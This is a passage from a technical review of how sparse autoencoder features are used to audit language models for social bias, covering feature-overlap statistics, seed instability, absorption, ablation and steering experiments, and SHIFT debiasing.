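| Gemma-2-2B | 37 | 45 | 37 | 37 | 36 | 38.4 | 117 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17 | 22 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 18.0 | 122 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 24 | 28 | 27 | 24 | 24 | 25.4 | 110 |
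| GPT-2 small | 35 | 42 | 35 | 36 | 38 | 37.2 | 113 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11.0 | 109 |

Some of the differences behind the index scores are only one feature. Llama's score of 109 comes from 12 shared features against a mean of 11. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, Islam leads Judaism by one feature, and Judaism had one fewer prompt. In the other three models, Islam leads by four to eight features.

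The best evidence for a real link is that Islam comes first in all five models. If the religions were interchangeable and the models independent, the chance of the same religion coming first in all five would be 1 in 625. But Simbeck and Mahran used the same prompts for every model, so a skewed word list could put the same religion first in all of them. Three of the models also belong to one family, so their results may not be independent.

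Simbeck and Mahran report that all the religious prompts together activated only 18 different features in Gemma-2-9B. That can't be right as described, because Islam alone shares 22 features with violence, and even a single prompt should contribute 20. The 18 may be a count of something narrower, such as features that several religions share, in which case it doesn't support their conclusion that this model has the most compact representation of religion.

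### Other explanations for the overlap

Every prompt begins with the same frame, "This is", and features that respond to those words could be in any prompt's top 20. Simbeck and Mahran chose a uniform frame so that its effect would be equal for all groups and average out. But adding the same number of shared features to every religion changes the index, because the index is a ratio. Suppose the frame accounts for 17 of the features that each religion shares with violence in Gemma-2-9B. Without them, Islam would share five features with violence and the other religions none, and Islam's index would rise from 122 to 500. The frame can therefore inflate every group's overlap and still hide a difference between groups. To remove its effect, an auditor could run neutral prompts such as "This is a chair" and drop every feature that also appears there.

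The format of a prompt can also mislead researchers who choose features by comparing two sets of prompts. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) examined 25 features from an 8-billion-parameter model. An earlier method had selected these features because they fired differently on a harmful request alone than on the same request inside a longer prompt meant to get around the model's safeguards. Lin, Sondhi and Qi found that 21 of the 25 fired almost exclusively at the first position of the plain request, which means they marked the beginning of a text rather than harmful intent.

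The word lists differ in more than religion. The Islamic list includes "burka" and "hijab", which often come up in political disputes, while the Buddhist list includes "vihara", "vesak" and "stupa", which are rare in English. If a model splits the Buddhist terms into pieces, the strongest features for those pieces may have little to do with Buddhism. Comparing only matched terms, such as each religion's holy book, place of worship and main festival, would be fairer.

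The study also lacks a null distribution. One could shuffle the 64 religious terms among the five groups thousands of times, recalculate the index each time, and count how often any group leads by as much as Islam does. This would show whether a lead of one feature, or of eight, is unusual. A group could still pass this test because its list has too many politically charged words, so the shuffle doesn't replace the matched terms.

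As with immigrants and crime, news coverage could explain some of the overlap, because a feature that fires on news stories about Islam and terrorism would be in both pools. That would be a real association in the model, but not necessarily a general link between Muslims and violence. Repeating the count with other common news subjects, such as elections, oil and migration, would help. If Islam also shared the most features with those, the result would not be specific to violence.

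Simbeck and Mahran's second measure gives a different ranking. They collected the texts that most strongly activate each religion's features and searched them for twelve words such as "terrorism", "attack" and "shooting". Islam had the highest share of matching texts in the three Gemma models, but Hinduism had the highest in GPT-2 small (7.13%, against 6.88% for Islam) and in Llama (4.44% against 3.23%). In Llama, Hinduism ranks first of the five religions by keywords but last by shared features. The researchers suggest that regional politics in the training data may explain this.

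The keyword search is also crude. Two of its twelve keywords are "attack", which matches heart attacks, and "radical", which matches free radicals in chemistry. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between Islam (2.02%) and the next-highest religions (1.87%) is about 35 texts out of 23,180. Since one feature can contribute several texts on the same subject, a handful of features could explain the gap.

### How close do random directions come?

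An auditor who measures closeness by direction needs to know how close two features would be by chance. The earlier figure of 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions (1/√4096) is the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions. A nearest neighbor is the closest of many directions, so its cosine is higher. About one draw in 32,000 from a bell curve lies more than four standard deviations above the mean, so in a dictionary of 32,768 random directions, each one's nearest neighbor would typically have a cosine of about 0.06. The closest of all 537 million pairs would reach about 0.09.

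Real features can easily exceed these values without being meaningfully related, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If nearly all the variation lay in 100 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions would be 0.1, and the nearest of 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.3 between features for immigrants and for crime would then be nearly five times the level for evenly spread directions, yet chance could still explain it. A better null distribution uses random directions with the same spread as the model's activations.

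Even the nearest neighbor may have an unrelated meaning. For six features in Gemma-2-2B, Lin and colleagues listed the nearest features by decoder direction and by the similarity of their labels. One fires on the name Robert, and its three listed neighbors by direction were a feature for smoking and its effects on health, another feature for Robert, and one for the word "once". The neighbors of a feature for quality and suitability made more sense, with labels about approval, improvement and "best".

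Lin and colleagues think that neighbors by direction resemble each other in how much of the preceding text they depend on. To measure this, they calculate how strongly the feature responds to a small change in each earlier word. If p(t) is the share of the total response that comes from position t, the feature's nonlocality is the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A feature that depends on a single word scores 0 bits, and one that depends equally on eight words scores 3. The Robert feature scores about 1 bit, and a feature for conditional and uncertain language scores about 5. In the six neighborhoods, features that were close by direction had similar scores, while features with similar labels often did not. Six neighborhoods is a small sample, but the Robert example is enough to show that an auditor can't treat a nearest neighbor as evidence of a shared topic. If a crime feature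 appeared next to an immigrant feature, the auditor would need to read texts that activate each and check that the features share more than a trait such as firing on a single noun.

### Clear labels from a random network

A neighborhood looks more convincing when its features have clear labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether clear labels are evidence that a model has learned anything. They made copies of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replacing the weights with random ones that kept the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. They trained SAEs on the activations of both the trained and random versions. Llama-3.1-70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the words marked in other texts were the ones that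 activate the feature.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, and the scores fell nearly to chance. This suggests that a random network scores well because it still responds consistently to the same word, so an SAE can find a feature for "mosque" even though the network has learned nothing about mosques.

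The random networks had simpler features than the trained models, which weakens the comparison's case against SAEs. Their features tended to fire on one or a few word pieces at every depth, whereas features in the trained models' later layers were less tied to particular words. The random versions of the smaller models also got relatively low scores. Heap and colleagues accept that some SAE features reflect learned computation, and object only to treating high average label scores as proof of it.

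An auditor could repeat the neighborhood analysis on a randomized copy of the model. If prompts about religion and violence shared features there too, the likely cause would be their shared words, such as "This is". Heap and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the trained word vectors and randomizes everything else. Using that version on the religion prompts would show how strongly the word vectors already link religion to violence before the model processes any context.

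### A different seed, a different dictionary

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. They then matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

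Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries shared only 42% of their features in one comparison and 30% in another, which used dictionaries with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1, but the feature's similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A feature can therefore be specific and easy to understand and still depend on the seed.

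Such a feature isn't necessarily false, because an SAE can often rebuild the same activation in more than one way, as in the toy example with "wife". But its neighborhood is only one of several possible descriptions of the model. If an auditor finds ten crime features near "immigrant", and each has a 30% chance of returning with a new seed, a second dictionary would contain about three of them. The real number might be higher, since Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbors return more often than isolated ones.

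An auditor can test for artifacts by training several SAEs with different seeds and keeping only the links that recur. Published collections may not allow this test. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between those SAEs may be partly due to the shared seed. Simbeck and Mahran used Gemma Scope for three of their five models.

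SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than top-k SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features recurred. More training increased the overlap, while using larger dictionaries or letting more features be active at once reduced it.

### Features made of other features

A dictionary's size affects both which concepts it contains and how finely it splits them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured how well the expanded dictionary reconstructed the activations. The reconstruction improved if the smaller dictionary had lacked that information, and got worse if the new feature duplicated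 something already there. Of the features in the 1,536-feature dictionary, 657 had no close match in the 768-feature one. One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure".

Larger dictionaries also contain features that combine several concepts, as "wife" did in the toy example. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each of three colors and three shapes. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination of color and shape, which add no new information.

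To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The parts of a rugby feature included Ireland and words that start with R. Given the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions.

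A feature for a combination of two concepts is close to the feature for each one, which can make an ordinary phrase look like a bias. Suppose "Muslim" and "extremist" have perpendicular directions, and the dictionary also has a feature for "Muslim extremist" whose direction is their sum, scaled to length 1. Its cosine with each part is 1/√2, or about 0.71. It would be one of the closest neighbors of "Muslim" only because the phrase is common enough in the SAE's training text to get its own feature, and a feature for "Muslim scientist" could be just as close.

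An auditor can test whether a neighbor is an artifact by splitting it into its parts and checking whether the dictionary has similar combinations for other religions. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. Their evidence comes from two small models, with dictionaries smaller than those for Claude.

### Features that fail to fire

Absorption happens when a specific feature fires in place of a general one, so the general feature misses texts that it seems to describe. *A is for Absorption* traces one case in Gemma-2-2B, where a feature that appears to detect words starting with S is inactive on "short" and a feature for the word "short" fires instead. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a probe finds for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main S feature's cosine. But the "short" feature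 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction as the main feature does.

Ablation confirmed this. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When the researchers removed the S direction from the feature before ablating it, the effect almost disappeared. So the feature carried information about the first letter that its label doesn't mention.

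They also reproduced absorption in a toy example with four perpendicular features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature fired only if the first did, the SAE learned the sum of both directions as the direction for the second, and it switched the first feature off whenever the second was present.

If an "imam" feature absorbed the "Muslim" direction in the same way, a count of shared features would miss any link that depends on the general "Muslim" feature. Absorption could also distort comparisons between religions, because groups that appear more often in the SAE's training text probably have more specific features. An auditor can check for absorption by training a probe for "Muslim" and collecting the texts where the probe detects the property but the general feature is off.

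Other features fail less obviously. They have high label scores but don't activate on many texts similar to the ones that activate them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

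That is only about 6% of the well-labeled features, but the true share may be higher. Tian and colleagues had already excluded almost four-fifths of their sample because the features fired too rarely or failed on shortened versions of their own texts. Poor imitation doesn't fully explain the misses, since human raters found 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its usual texts, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

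A good label score can therefore be misleading, because a label may fit the texts that activate a feature even when the feature misses many other texts that fit the label. Suppose a feature for Christians fires on 90% of texts about Christians, and a feature for Hindus fires on only 40% of texts about Hindus. The Hindu feature would seem to have fewer links to violence because it fires less often. Before comparing two groups, an auditor should measure how often each feature fires on new texts about its group.

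### Would larger dictionaries solve this?

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) offers the most detailed defense of SAEs against these findings. In this theory, each activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed set, and larger dictionaries recover more of this set, starting with the most common features. So two imperfect dictionaries can differ a great deal even if the model has one true set of features.

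They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features matched a direction in every larger dictionary with a cosine of at least 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data, the shared portion was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

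They also found general features that disappeared and then came back as dictionaries grew. The smallest dictionary had a feature that reliably detected words starting with "a". Medium-sized dictionaries split off features for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", and the general feature missed many of those words. In the largest dictionaries, it caught more of them again. When the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many features at once as the largest, this drop in detection disappeared. So some absorption may come from too strict a limit on how many features can be active at once.

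Other evidence suggests that size alone won't solve the problem. *A is for Absorption* reports the effect in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and concludes that adjusting size or sparsity is not enough. Tian and colleagues found that features in larger dictionaries missed more of the matching texts on average, across seven types of SAE and sizes up to about a million features. Part of the disagreement may arise because these studies used next-word models, while Peng and colleagues used embedding models. Peng and colleagues' results concern stability across sizes and training texts, so they don't contradict the differences Paulo and Belrose found between seeds. Even if the theory is right, features for small religious or ethnic groups would be among the last to become reliable.

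Another proposal is to train the SAE on a single subject. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These captured 15 to 20% more of the variance than comparable SAEs from Gemma Scope. An SAE trained only on texts about religious groups might likewise learn concepts that a general one lacks. But if a third of the texts about Muslims concerned terrorism and almost none of the texts about Buddhists did, the SAE would be more likely to learn features that combine Islam with violence. To avoid this, the texts about each group would need to cover the same subjects in similar proportions.

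## Do the features found change what the model does?

A feature can recur with every random seed and activate on the right texts, yet have no effect on the model's answers. Only an intervention that changes the feature's activation can show whether it is able to affect them. To show that the model normally uses the feature, the change must also stay within the range the activation takes on ordinary text.

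### Ablation, steering and their controls

If feature i fires with strength f_i and has direction d_i, the simplest way to ablate it is to subtract its contribution, so that the model continues from

h − f_i d_i

Many studies instead run the activation through the SAE, set f_i to zero and pass on the remaining reconstruction, ĥ − f_i d_i. This also discards everything the SAE failed to capture, h − ĥ, which can affect the output more than removing the feature does. If the ablation lowers the rate of "yes" answers to applicants like Lakisha by 3 points, and passing on the full reconstruction lowers it by 2.5, only about half a point comes from removing the feature. The ablation should therefore be compared with the full reconstruction, not the untouched model.

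Ablating a feature can have a different effect from ablating its direction. In the toy dictionary, the sentence about somebody's wife had the activation (3, 4), and only the "wife" feature fired. Ablating the "woman" feature changes nothing because its strength is already zero, but ablating the "woman" direction removes the 3 and leaves (0, 4). So when ablating a feature has no effect, another feature may be carrying the same information.

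Removing almost anything disturbs a model a little, so the auditor also needs to ablate other features of equal size for comparison. Liu and Deng (2026) do this well in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* They picked features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B whose directions promote a cluster of related words, such as "freezer" and "frozen". They paired each one with a feature of matched size that fired at the same position but promoted no such cluster. Then they ablated each and measured the change in the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the first feature's top word. The chosen feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the chosen features and 0.02 to 0.13 for their partners. They tested each feature on the text that activates it most, so its typical effect is probably smaller.

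Steering needs the same comparison, with equally strong pushes along other features and at strengths that real names produce.

### Estimating thousands of effects at once

Ablating 32,768 features one by one takes 32,768 runs of the model for every input. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It starts from a number m that summarizes the output, such as the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Patching replaces a value a inside one run with the value a′ from another run, and the exact effect is the resulting change in m. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give the standard approximation:

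effect ≈ ∇_a m · (a′ − a)

The gradient ∇_a m measures how fast m changes when a changes slightly. Computing it takes two forward runs and one backward pass, however many features there are. Setting a′ to zero gives an estimate of the effect of ablation.

Suppose a race feature fires at strength 2 on Lakisha's application and 0 on Emily's, and m falls by 0.05 for each unit of strength. Replacing Lakisha's value with Emily's would raise m by about (−0.05) × (0 − 2) = 0.1. That changes a "no" to a "yes" only if m started between −0.1 and 0, so a real effect on the score can change very few decisions.

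The approximation assumes that the slope is constant from a to a′. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most features, but its estimates were too low in the earliest layers. They got better estimates there by taking the slope at ten points between a and a′.

How strongly a feature fires is a much worse guide to its effect than its attribution is. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten that fired most strongly. A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, was one of the five most influential but ranked 70th by how strongly it fired. Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, but a count based on the 20 strongest features per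 prompt, like the one in the study of religion and violence, would have missed the Lakers feature.

### Stereotypes from probe to output

Tumurchuluun and colleagues compare these methods most directly, because they used probes, attribution patching and feature ablation on the same three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Their probes best distinguished correct answers from stereotyped ones at layer 15 of 32 in Llama and at layers 21 to 23 in the other two models.

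For the attribution patching, the researchers compared questions with and without the sentence that settles the answer. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the extra sentence explains that the grandson was struggling with the app. At each layer, they estimated how far the activation from the fuller version would push the model toward the right answer. The estimates were largest in the final layer of all three models. In Llama, their average size was 0.394 in that layer and 0.237 across all layers. Probe accuracy therefore peaked earlier than attribution, by 36% of the model's depth in Qwen, 48% in Gemma and 53% in Llama.

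Part of this gap follows from the patching method. The final layer's activation at the last position completely determines the next word, so replacing it has the full effect. The effect of patching should therefore peak late for anything that affects the answer, whether a stereotype or verb tense. The two methods also made different comparisons: the probes compared two answers to one question, while the patching compared two versions of the question. The result is a good reason not to choose a layer for an intervention by probe accuracy alone, but it is weaker evidence that the models store a stereotype in the middle layers and apply it at the end.

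Next, the researchers searched four collections of SAEs for features that respond differently to a stereotyped answer and its alternative, such as "grandfather" and "grandson", when the question doesn't give enough information to choose between them. In Llama-Scope, a public collection for Llama-3.1-8B, they kept 1,741 features, of which 139 had published labels. For 123 of these (88.5%), the label matched the social category the feature was meant to represent.

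This match is weak evidence that the features encode stereotypes, because a feature for old people would activate on "grandfather" and not on "grandson" even in a model that doesn't associate old age with struggling with phones. Most of the labels describe groups or their traits, such as gendered pronouns, family roles, body weight and psychiatric conditions. They show that the search found the groups, but not that it found the model's associations with them.

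The ablations were a better test. Tumurchuluun and colleagues removed features one at a time and scored the model in English, Spanish and Dutch on SHADES, a multilingual set of stereotypes. A negative change in score means less bias.

| SAE collection | Features active at once | Features ablated | Mean change in bias | Ablations that reduced bias | Significant reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
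| Llama-Scope | 50 | 535 | −0.0553 | 62.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-Scope | about 158 | 744 | −0.0156 | 58.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen, multilingual | about 26,893 | 702 | −0.0008 | 50.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama, multilingual | about 10,827 | 499 | +0.0002 | 43.4% | 1.8% |

Each significance test covers one feature and one type of bias, so Llama-Scope alone has about 11,000 tests, and the researchers did not correct for this number. With a two-sided test and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce significant reductions in 2.5% of cases. Llama-Scope's share is nearly four times that. The shares for Gemma-Scope and Qwen are only a little above 2.5%, and the last share is below it. The tests reuse the same stereotypes, so they are not independent, and small departures from 2.5% mean little.

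Even the Llama-Scope result may not come from ablating the features. The ablation passes the SAE's reconstruction to the rest of the model without adding back what the reconstruction missed, and the study includes no random features for comparison. If the reconstruction alone made Llama score as less biased, most ablations would seem to reduce bias. The averages fit this explanation, since the effect is largest for the sparsest SAEs, which tend to reconstruct least accurately, and vanishes for the two collections that are hardly sparse. They also fit a simpler explanation. When only 50 features are active, each one carries more of the activation, so removing one has a larger effect. Ablating random features from the same SAEs would help separate the two explanations.

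Two of the collections belong to the same Llama model, yet one gives an average effect of −0.055 and the other gives zero. An auditor with only one of these collections could easily have mistaken a property of the SAE for a property of the model.

Removing single features also increased bias in some cases and reduced it in others. On average, removing features chosen for disability increased bias by 0.280 in Llama-Scope and reduced it by 0.090 in Gemma-Scope. Removal may increase bias because a feature that fires on a stereotyped answer can help the model recognize the stereotype and avoid it. Between 6 and 18% of the features had similar effects across the three languages, but none had similar effects across social categories. So neither a feature's label nor its effect on one kind of bias predicts how removing it will affect another kind.

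### Steering bias features in Claude

The best-known steering experiments, by Templeton and colleagues, used a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Asked to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and", Claude suggested some versions with "she" and some with "he". When the researchers held the feature for gender gaps in professions at five times its highest observed strength, Claude used only "she" and "her", and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. When they held a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its observed maximum, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it.

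These features clearly have a strong effect on what the model does when they are set to strengths that ordinary text does not reach. Templeton and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean Claude would say racist things in normal operation, since they were forcing it to do something it had been trained to resist.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at steering factors from −20 to 20. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 for every feature and fell sharply outside that range, so the bias tests used only factors within it.

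Raising the gender feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score on BBQ by 10%. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature does not fire particularly on texts about age bias. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature about immigration increased anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

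Anthropic calls these off-target effects and suggests that the underlying concepts may be correlated. For example, the abortion feature might overlap with a general partisan direction. If so, steering revealed a link between abortion and immigration that would not show up when features are grouped by the texts they fire on, because the abortion feature doesn't appear to fire on texts about immigration. But steering can also change answers by disrupting the model, and the scores were noisy because each question had only ten sampled answers.

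Steering with a feature for multiple perspectives and balance was more promising for reducing bias. At a steering factor of 5, it lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17% without reducing accuracy. However, in a small preliminary comparison on abortion and immigration, changing the prompt was about as effective and precise as steering.

### A race feature in clinical notes

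Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, tested whether a race feature matters on realistic tasks. They ran hospital discharge summaries through two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and recorded the highest strength each feature reached in each summary. They then trained a probe on these strengths to predict whether the patient was Black or White, though only 4.3% of the summaries mention race.

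In both models, the feature with the most weight in the probe had a label about African-American ethnicity. That feature alone distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It fired on "African American" and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also fired on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

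The researchers gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked for each patient's race and whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering with the feature for Black patients raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the models' written explanations for the steered answers mentioned race.

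These effects are very large, but the study's design probably exaggerates them. Ahsan and Wallace used 100 other summaries to choose the steering strength with the highest ratio of "yes" answers to a measure of how unnatural the text had become. This favors strengths that produce more "yes" answers. The two groups were also steered differently, because the features for White patients came from later layers, as those in the middle layers also fired on phrases such as "white blood cell". Since the models had to state the patient's race first, some of the effect may come from the words "African American" in their own output.

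The next experiment removed the feature instead. The models generated 500 fictional patients with each condition, and the researchers counted how many were Black.

| Condition | Model size | No intervention | Prompt against stereotypes | Feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2 billion | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2 billion | 85% | 71% | 52% |
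| Uterine fibroids | 9 billion | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation worked better than prompting in all three cases. Here the model had to choose a race itself, and one feature evidently had a strong influence on that choice.

The results were much weaker when the model was asked about a particular patient. Ahsan and Wallace took real notes, added only the patient's race, and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. In a fourth task, they asked whether to give a patient pain medication. Race shifted the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by a small but significant amount in all five combinations of task and model. For fibroids, the shift was 0.51 toward "yes" for Black patients. For pain medication, it was 0.17 toward "yes" for Black patients in the smaller model and 0.20 toward "yes" for White patients in the larger one.

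The researchers then ablated every feature they could find for race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. This changed the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits by at most 2.9%. The racial gap shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and by 0.03 out of 0.18 for high blood pressure in pregnancy. The other three gaps did not change. Ablating race features in five layers at once worked no better. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five cases, though it overcorrected in the cocaine task.

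So race influenced these decisions, and the race feature could strongly affect the output, but the feature accounted for little of race's influence. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex notes the models spread information about race over many features and mix it with clinical concepts. If that is right, removing all of it could also damage the models' medical judgment. Another possibility is that the SAEs do a poor job of dividing race into features. (In a study of mortgage decisions, the SAEs had no race feature to remove.) *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness* closed most of the gaps in its hiring experiments by removing whole race and gender directions, but it used different models and tasks. Someone would need to try both kinds of removal on the same notes to tell which explanation is right.

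### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The most successful correction with SAE features comes from Marks and colleagues. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by learning gender alone. They tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

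Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), uses attribution to list the features that most affect the classifier. A person reads the texts that activate each feature and decides whether it is relevant to the task. Here the list had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 irrelevant, many because they responded to gender. They ablated those 55 and, in a further step, retrained the classifier on the same skewed data. They kept the part of the activation that the SAE misses, which many ablation studies don't do, so reconstruction error can't explain the result.

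The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reruns the experiment and argues that the task is too easy to show what SAEs add. It reports that ablating ten features at the model's input, where each activation represents only one word or word piece, worked nearly as well as ablating all 55. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr." from the biographies before training worked better still. The table combines the two sets of results. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, and 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

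| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Only ten input features ablated | 85.6% | – | 72.3% |
| Gendered words deleted before training | 93.7% | – | 89.2% |
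| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The figure for deleted words comes from a classifier on an earlier layer. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, the same method reached 86.5%. A commenter on the post accepts the main criticism but points out that SHIFT can reveal a misleading signal nobody had noticed, whereas deleting gendered words requires knowing that gender is the problem.

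*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the test on three language models and reports that a more efficient way of finding the features does about as well as SHIFT. It uses the same task, so the objection still applies. The experiment also has limited bearing on latent associations, because the classifier learned to link nurses with women from its training data, not from Pythia. SHIFT does show that when a classifier relies on gender, ablating the right features can stop it from doing so.

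### Choosing features by their effects

Most of the studies above chose features by what they fire on. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that this is often the wrong criterion. They give each feature two scores, both based on the words that its direction promotes most. The input score is high if the feature fires on those words, and the output score is high if steering with the feature makes the model produce them. In Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores had relatively little effect, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

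This makes sense because labels usually describe when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, while an intervention acts through the decoder direction.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested the same idea on 90 SAEs for three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They ranked the SAEs separately by how well labels predicted when their features fire and by how well the features steered the model. The rank correlation was about 0.30, meaning that in about 65% of pairs, the SAE with better labels also steered better. They then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the probabilities of the most likely next words. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over selecting by Arad and colleagues' output score. Among the features chosen this way, the correlation between label quality and steering disappeared.

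Even selecting features for their effect on the output doesn't guarantee that they can be used for steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes an experiment that discarded features with almost no influence on the output and then increased the steering strength step by step. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the remaining features at layer 20 had not responded at the highest strength, compared with 46% at layer 36. A failed steering test in a late layer may therefore only mean that the steering was too weak.

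A feature's neighbors may help researchers choose which features to ablate or steer. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), the features with the best statistical scores for a behavior are not the best set for steering it. Features whose directions are close to a probe's direction steer about as well as the top-scoring ones. This would be expected if the SAE had split one concept into several features, and it suggests ablating or steering neighboring features together. It doesn't show that a neighbor with a different meaning, such as a crime feature near an immigrant feature, affects how the model treats immigrants.

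Choosing features by their effect can also mislead an audit. An auditor who searches thousands of features for those that change hiring decisions will find some, but the ones with the largest effect may only make the model more likely to say "no". A feature is evidence of an association only if it also responds to the applicant's group and its effect appears again on new applications.

### Are SAEs any better than plain probes?

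If an auditor already knows that the concept is race, a probe or a difference in means may be enough, without an SAE. Peng and colleagues review two large comparisons from 2025 that support this view. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognizing the names of basketball players, on either the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B or SAE features. The classifiers trained on SAE features did no better, even when data were scarce or labels were unreliable. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, and four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected them better than the SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning also steered the model better than the SAE did. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

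SAEs lose at detection because their features can't add information about a concept and the reconstruction leaves some out. The features are computed from the activation, so they can contain only information that the activation already has.

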